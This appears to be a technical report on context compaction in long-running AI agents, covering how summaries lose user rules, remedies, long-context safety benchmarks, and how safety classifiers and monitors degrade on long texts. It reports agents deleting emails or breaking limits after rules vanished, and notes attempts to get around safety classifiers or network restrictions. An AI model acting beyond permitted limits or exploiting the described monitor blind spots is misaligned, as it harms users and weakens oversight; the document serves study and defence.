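An agent that runs long enough will fill any context window. Its software can then replace the older text with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes. Developers call this compaction. It lets a run continue for hours or days, but anything the summary leaves out is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere.

### How compaction works

Suppose the coding agent from the previous section has a million-token window, and the user's first message contains the rule against touching customer records. The steps below follow OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, as described in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

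1. After each step, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a set threshold. Most programs use about 90% to 95% of the window.
2. At the threshold, the software asks the model for a summary. OpenCode's request lists the work done so far, the files involved, the next steps and any user constraints "that should persist".
3. The software discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
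4. The agent carries on from perhaps 5,000 tokens instead of 900,000. At the next compaction, it summarises the old summary together with the newer steps.

If the first summary covers the repair work but omits the rule against touching customer records, nothing in the agent's context forbids it to touch them. The agent can reopen a file to recover a forgotten detail of the code, but it can't recover the rule that way because the rule was only in the user's message.

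A rule is safer in the system prompt because most software keeps that text unchanged when it summarises the context. Chen gave agents the same rules in different places and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user message, a memory entry or a tool result, but did not rise when it was in a system message.

### Other ways to shorten the history

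Software can also clear old tool results, which are often the bulkiest part of an agent's context. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The user's messages stay intact, and the context still shows which files the agent opened, so the agent can reopen them. But messages and reasoning still accumulate, so clearing only delays the first summary.

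Another method saves the full history to a file before the model summarises it, and includes the file's location in the summary. The agent can in principle recover everything from the file, but it has little reason to search for a rule it no longer knows about.

Software can also keep some passages word for word, and the results depend on which ones it keeps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start. In Chen's tests, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the software simply dropped the oldest text, and in 26% when a model summarised it. They never broke it when the software kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule.

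Salle and colleagues compared several methods on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research. All the methods compacted the context at 160,000 tokens. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the same model | 0.59 | 0.38 | Baseline |
| The same, plus clearing old tool results | Near baseline | Near baseline | Near baseline |
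| The same, plus a file with the full history | Near baseline | 0.24 | Near baseline |
| Summary made after removing older reasoning | 0.43 | No drop | No drop |
| Summary by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | Near baseline |

No method clearly beat an ordinary summary. With three papers and two runs of each, only large differences are informative. The results suggest that developers should test a method on the model that will use it, since Haiku's summaries worked for Opus 4.6 but not for the two OpenAI models.

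### Why task scores barely change

Salle and colleagues also varied the trigger point for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context 15 times per run on average at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, and Opus 4.6 went from five times to less than once. Both models have million-token windows, and their task scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, but its scores on a second benchmark stayed flat.

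Salle and colleagues' explanation is that these benchmarks are an easy test of compaction. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is saved in files that it can reread. An agent can therefore forget most of what it did and still finish the task.

### Which instructions disappear

In the second benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had another model check whether each summary still contained each rule. A person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the model. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept that the person considered lost, so the figures below probably understate how often rules were lost.

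| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Across the three models, the first summary of a run was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise occurs because Opus 4.6 compacts less often, so the later averages come mainly from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

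Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions with users. All were still in force when compaction began, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of the process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent may change. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and process instructions and limits again had the heaviest losses.

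Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. The summary would then say what to build, but it may leave out an instruction to pause for review, because an agent can easily continue without pausing.

### Why another study found much heavier losses

Wang and colleagues added one instruction to the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, had a model summarise the history once, and checked whether the summary contained the instruction. On average, only 17% of instructions appeared in the summary, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions.

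One reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues counted only side constraints, which govern how a task should proceed without changing its goal, whereas more than a third of the instructions in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which summaries rarely lose. This is only a partial explanation, because about 64% of the process instructions and limits in those sessions survived too.

The histories were also artificial. For one setting, Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate chats into one long conversation, so the instruction appeared to belong to a chat that had ended long before. The agents had produced the histories without the added instruction, so nothing later in the text referred to it. But even in a set of coding runs where the constraints had been present from the beginning, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

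The model that writes the summary probably matters most. On ProgramBench, given the same rules and summary request, GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9% of the rules, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and Opus 4.6 kept 83%. That range is wider than the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open models, and the one proprietary model they tested, GPT-5.4 mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Because the results vary this much, neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate.

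### What happens over several summaries

If each summary independently keeps 81% of the instructions, then after five summaries

0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35

so about 35% remain. At the rates for particular kinds of instruction, 73% of the feature requirements would remain but only 11% of the process instructions.

The ProgramBench figures allow a check on this calculation. The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept 69% of what was left, less than 3% would have remained after ten summaries, but 36% remained.

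Real losses are slower partly because some instructions are easier to keep than others. Suppose that half of them have a 97% chance of surviving each summary and the other half have a 65% chance. On average, 81% remain after the first summary and 49% after five. The loss slows because most of the instructions that are easily lost disappear early. A rule that survives the first summary is also now in a much shorter text, so the model is less likely to overlook it next time. Users may also repeat an instruction when they notice that the agent has stopped following it.

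Repetition can still do serious damage. In Chen's tests, the rate of violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, posted about an accident with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She had told it to confirm before acting on her inbox, but it began rapidly deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The deletions alone don't prove this, since agents also break rules that are still in their context.

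Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They told an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the software sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

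Chen's results are very similar. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary lacked it, and never when the summary contained it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as deleting a production database.

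The link between losing an instruction and breaking it is much weaker in the study by Salle and colleagues. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that lacked it and 0.3% of those that contained it. In the coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the lost instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the surviving ones. Either difference could be due to chance.

Salle and colleagues write that rule-breaking on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain how it started. Their detailed figures support this only for Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs in which it broke any rules. This happened in only 1 of 11 such runs for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In most of their other rule-breaking runs, the GPT models first broke a rule after a summary that omitted it. But nearly all of these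 models' summaries omitted at least one rule, so this timing is weak evidence that the omission caused the violation.

These findings are compatible because a lost rule does most harm when the agent's next natural step would break it, and the tests gave agents very different opportunities to do so. Chen always followed compaction with a request that the rule forbade, and Wang and colleagues told the agent to continue a half-finished clean-up. But an agent rebuilding a program may go through many summaries without any reason to use the internet.

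### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to store the rules separately and add them to the context after every compaction. When Chen restored the exact wording this way, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in all seven models. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the reminder did not make them refuse too much.

Wang and colleagues identified the rules with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the setting. When the main model had to choose between two answers, only one of which followed the instruction, adding the list raised the share of correct choices from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The small model would miss a rule in a document that the agent opened, because it reads only user messages. The software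 also needs a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn.

Restating a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. At least one summary had also wrongly described the task as deleting promotional emails rather than suggesting deletions, and a restated rule then conflicts with the description of the task.

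### Checking the summary

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes software that removes unsupported additions from summaries. It splits a summary into entries, uses a judging model to check whether each one has a source in the tool results or the previous summary, and deletes those that don't. In summaries produced with OpenClaw's prompt, 68% of the entries listing remaining work had no such source. Of 35 failed runs, 29 failed because the agent carried out a specific summary entry. In one, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for, but the summary only mentioned sending the list, so the agent sent every title.

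This filter raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. It can only delete, so it can't restore a missing rule. It also doesn't count the user's original request as a source, because the software in these tests keeps that request in full. In a program like OpenCode, where the summary replaces the request, the same filter might delete the only remaining copy of a rule.

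Omissions are harder to detect because every sentence in a summary can be accurate while something important is missing. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) attributes about 90% of compaction failures to omissions. In the system it describes, the agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judging model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans the agent has just used, and the software corrects it if necessary. The system raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. It also cut total time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

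The check covers only two to four steps on average. That was enough to catch most of the errors that affected the agent's work, but the check would probably not test a rule about something the agent will do 50 steps later.

### Training models to summarise

Developers can also train a model on runs that include compaction. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own summaries during training, and the reward for completing the task applies to those summaries as well as to its other actions. With this training, GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. The developers of GLM-5.2 used the method to train it.

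Training a model with a reward for task success does little to preserve rules that aren't needed to complete the task. An agent that fixes the fault but ignores a request to ask before deleting files still earns the full reward. Such training could even teach a model to leave the request out of its summaries, although the study did not test this.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a second objective, which is that the agent should behave as it would have with the full history. For each token that the agent writes after compaction, they compare the model's probabilities given the summary, p, with its probabilities given the full history, q:

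distortion = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Suppose, as an invented example, that the choice is between "ask" and "delete". With the full history, the model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. With a summary that lacks the rule, it gives them 60% and 40%, so the distortion is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.2. If the summary keeps the rule and the probabilities stay the same, the distortion is zero.

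Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with a working context of 32,000 tokens. The model scored 62.8% on a web research test, compared with 58.2% when they trained it only on task success. A version trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction scored 63.8%. The distortion measure can protect rules as well as facts, but only rules that affect the agent's behaviour before the next compaction.

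### Leaving the original text outside the context

Recursive language models keep the full text outside the context, where the model searches it with code and passes parts of it to further calls, so they don't need a summary. Salle and colleagues cite results in which a GPT-5-based agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test, but only 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A summary can hold the few facts needed for the first test but not the thousands of details needed for the second.

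The model has to search for the right thing, as it does with a history saved to a file. If the stored text contains a rule, the main model has to find it and include it in any further call that might break it. This approach therefore preserves information better than it keeps the model following rules, and software should still place the rules directly in the context.

### What a larger window changes

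A larger window postpones compaction. If an agent adds 2,500 tokens per step and compacts at 90% of its window, a run of 1,000 steps needs 13 summaries with a 200,000-token window but only two with a million-token window.

Each of those summaries has to cover more text, however. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept as many as 90% of instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew. One of the better methods kept 36% at 100,000 tokens. A method that kept 90% at each of ten short compactions would keep almost the same share in the end, 35%, if the losses were independent. Wang and colleagues did not test repeated compaction, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having fewer summaries may help less than their number implies.

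Until the first compaction, the exact wording of every rule stays in the context. But the input also gets longer, which many models handle less well, and each rule competes with more of the agent's own output. Salle and colleagues compacted the contexts of the million-token models at no more than 38% of their windows, so their results do not show whether waiting until the window is nearly full would be better or worse. A short list of rules near the end of the context helps either way, because it protects the rules from a poor summary and keeps them close to the agent's next action.

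## How long-context behaviour is tested and monitored

Some of the failures described so far appear only after dozens of messages, hundreds of steps or several summaries, so tests on short prompts are unlikely to reveal them. They also miss failures that are rare at any one step but likely over a long run.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance p of a serious error at every step, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one error in n steps is then

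1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.2% for a 20-step task, about 10% for 1,000 steps and 63% for 10,000 steps.

A developer needs about 30,000 error-free steps to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing that many steps without an error. This is still a weak guarantee for long runs, since up to 63% of 10,000-step runs could contain an error. The developer would need about 300 error-free runs of that length, or three million steps, to show that fewer than 1% contain an error.

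### When the failure rate changes during a run

Each step adds to the context for the next, so in practice the steps are not independent. Suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 10 million at the first step and grows in proportion to the step number. A developer who runs 1,500 tests of 20 steps each, again 30,000 steps in total, has a 97% chance of seeing no errors. But a 10,000-step run would fail more than 99% of the time, because the chance of an error reaches 1 in 1,000 by the last step. An estimate based on the average chance of an error per step in the tests, about 1 in a million, would put the failure rate at only 1%.

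The rate can also jump, as it did in *Governance Decay* when the software summarised the history. A test that ended before the first summary would have missed the jump. Dependence can also help the agent, since an agent that has followed a rule 400 times has 400 good examples in its context. In either case, the developer has to test complete runs of realistic length and count how many fail.

### Safety benchmarks with long documents

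Most safety benchmarks consist of short questions. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. The instructions cover seven kinds of harm and six tasks, such as summarising and role-playing. Each of 16 models answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both answers were safe.

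All the models scored lower with the document than with the instruction alone. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the instruction alone required only one safe answer. The last column below shows the score a model would get if the document made no difference and its two answers were independent.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document | Expected from needing two safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
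| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two answers to the same request usually agree more often than independent answers would, so the scoring probably explains less of the drop than this column suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, it could explain at most about a third.

Lu and colleagues also tested content and length separately on four models. At a fixed length, all four were least safe when the document was relevant to the request. When the researchers lengthened the document, adding the most relevant paragraphs first, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe. GPT-4o's safety fell sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, so for that model the subject of the text seems to matter more than its length. These models are from 2024, so the rates are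 out of date.

### Whether safety falls together with capability

A model may answer unsafely because it failed to detect harmful material in a long text, or because it detected the material and complied anyway. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built LongSafetyBench to distinguish these cases. The benchmark, introduced in a separate paper also called *LongSafety*, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, averaging 41,900 tokens. The four options typically represent misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, detecting the risk but answering unsafely, and answering safely.

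Llama 3.1 8B chose the safe answer 43% of the time. It noticed the risk but chose an unsafe answer 20% of the time, and it did not recognise the risk in the remaining 37%. Limited ability therefore explains much of its poor safety score, but not all of it. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worse on general long-context tests but chose the safe answer more often, 49% of the time.

Training experiments also suggest the two are partly separate. Each row below shows Llama 3.1 8B after training on general long-context examples mixed with one kind of safety data.

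| Safety data added | General long-context score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 43.2% |
| An existing set of short safety examples | 37.1 | 44.7% |
| The new safety examples without their long texts | 38.4 | 50.4% |
| The new safety examples with their long texts | 37.8 | 54.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety examples and general long-context training are not enough, although the third row shows that short versions of the right tasks produced nearly two-thirds of the gain.

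When the researchers raised the length limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the safety scores of the six models they tested changed by at most about six points. However, many of the texts were probably too short to fill the larger limit. Choosing a safe option from a list is also easier than writing a safe answer.

### What developers test before release

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes tests on conversations of several turns. Policy experts specify a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages, so the simulated user can respond to what the tested model says. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The history is still artificial, and the description of the method does not give a typical conversation length.

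In the tests on suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately in only 69% of conversations. With the prompt used on Anthropic's own website, these figures rose to 100% and 90%. Of the five models compared, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest single-message score, at 99.7%, and the lowest conversation score, at 54%, although the conversation score has a margin of error of 14 points.

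As with the earlier Claude models, the gap is partly due to the conversation test's broader standard. The 69% also does not show a decline from Opus 4.5's 86%. Anthropic says in its Claude Sonnet 5 card that it has since updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new adversarial behaviour.

Anthropic also monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, about 10% of runs with 1,000 completions would include such an attempt. The true share could be much lower or higher, because the published figure is an upper limit, combines short and long tasks, and leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

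OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the breaches that later appeared in its model for very long runs. One breach came only after an hour of attempts, so a ten-minute test would have missed it. OpenAI now argues that tests should match real runs in length as well as content. It says that better results on the tests it built from these incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. Tests built from past incidents are realistic, but they cannot cover a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

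### How safety classifiers fail on long texts

Developers often use a second, usually smaller model to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested how well such safety classifiers work on long texts. They took short passages already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 benchmarks and placed each at one of five positions in harmless Wikipedia text. The resulting texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, or roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens.

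One study tested 13 open models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 classifiers. On average, the share of unsafe passages they detected fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts, while the share of safe passages they labelled correctly fell by only 1.3 points.

| Classifier | Unsafe detected, 256 words | Unsafe detected, 4,096 words | Unsafe detected, 32,768 words | Safe recognised, 256 words | Safe recognised, 32,768 words |
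|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% |

The average for safe passages changed little because the classifiers moved in opposite directions. Eleven of the 15 recognised more safe passages as the text grew, but only because they labelled more texts safe, whether or not they were. ShieldGemma reached 100% by labelling every text safe. The other four recognised fewer, mainly because some of their outputs no longer followed the required format and counted as errors.

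### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text makes the input longer and also dilutes the unsafe passage. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts from repeated copies of the unsafe passage alone, so that length increased without dilution. Detection fell by 18 points in these texts, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%, when harmless text filled the space. Dilution therefore seems to cause about two-thirds of the larger loss. This split is approximate, because repeated copies give the classifier many chances to detect the unsafe material and may understate the effect of length.

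The researchers then measured attention in six classifiers. The longest texts were 128 times longer than the shortest, but the unsafe passage's share of attention at the point of decision fell only to between a third and a fifth of its level in the shortest texts. This drop was still enough to change the classifiers' decisions. When the researchers let the classifiers attend only to the unsafe passage and the standard instructions around it, detection in texts of 8,192 words or more rose from 48% to 70%.

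### Two corrections and their costs

Both corrections in *LongGuard* work without retraining the classifier. The simpler one splits the text into portions of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately and labels the whole text unsafe if any portion is unsafe. The other adjusts the few attention heads that focus most strongly on unsafe passages. Their attention scores are divided by a number below one before the softmax, which gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of the attention. The settings come from a lookup table and depend on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. This correction applies only to texts that the classifier first labelled safe.

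The results below are averages for six classifiers. The F1 score, also used in GraphWalks, falls with both missed unsafe texts and false alarms.

| Method | F1 score, all lengths | False alarms on safe texts | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Checking portions | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Adjusting attention | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

On the longest texts, checking portions of the text raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 79.4. Across five sets of tests, including published attacks and long model answers, checking portions raised scores by an average of 21.8 points and adjusting attention raised them by 12.6. The gains varied widely between classifiers. Checking portions improved one Nemotron classifier by 40 points but did not improve PolyGuard, which was already good at long texts.

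The formula for rare failures also explains the extra false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe portions and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of safe texts with 64 portions. In the actual tests with 32,768 words, false alarms rose from 35% with 64 portions to 75% with 512.

The loss of detection also occurred when the surrounding text was chat, program code or Chinese, so it is not limited to English Wikipedia. But the texts were artificial, with a short unsafe passage placed in unrelated material. All the classifiers were small, with at most 20 billion weights, so the results may not apply to a leading model that monitors another model.

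### Single actions, portions and whole runs

Some unwanted behaviour is visible only across several passages. Suppose a user tells the coding agent at the start not to touch customer records. At step 40, the agent opens a file showing that a maintenance script updates customer addresses. At step 300, it runs the script to fix something else. A monitor that sees only step 300 finds a routine command, and one that reads the last 50 steps misses both the rule and the file. A monitor with the complete record can connect the command to the file and the rule.

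| What the monitor checks | What it is good at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Stopping a clearly forbidden command before it runs | A harmful result of steps that each look acceptable |
| Fixed portions | Finding a short unsafe passage in a long text | A connection between distant portions |
| The whole run | Comparing what the agent does with its instructions and earlier steps | A short passage in a very long record |

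OpenAI moved towards whole-run review because its checks on single actions had missed sequences of this kind. Its replay of earlier cases is encouraging, but does not show how much the complete record helped, because OpenAI had also changed other safeguards. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original action. A clean replay can therefore be due to chance.

A smaller result from Lu and colleagues supports giving a reviewer more context. An answer that repeats attack methods from a document to explain defences can look unsafe to a judge that was not given the document. Adding a summary of the document to their automatic judge's input raised its accuracy from 89.6% to 92.0% on 500 answers, a gain of only 12 answers.

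A long window also lets a monitor or an agent keep a full policy in context. A 100-page policy would take about 3% of a million-token window. But the restored rules that worked so well in *Governance Decay* were only a sentence or two long, so that result does not show that a model would apply 100 pages equally well.

Reviewing the whole record once at the end is cheap but cannot stop an action in progress. If a run has 400 steps of 2,500 tokens and the monitor rereads everything after each step, it processes about 200 million tokens instead of one million. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input would cost about $22 with caching, compared with $2 for a single review.
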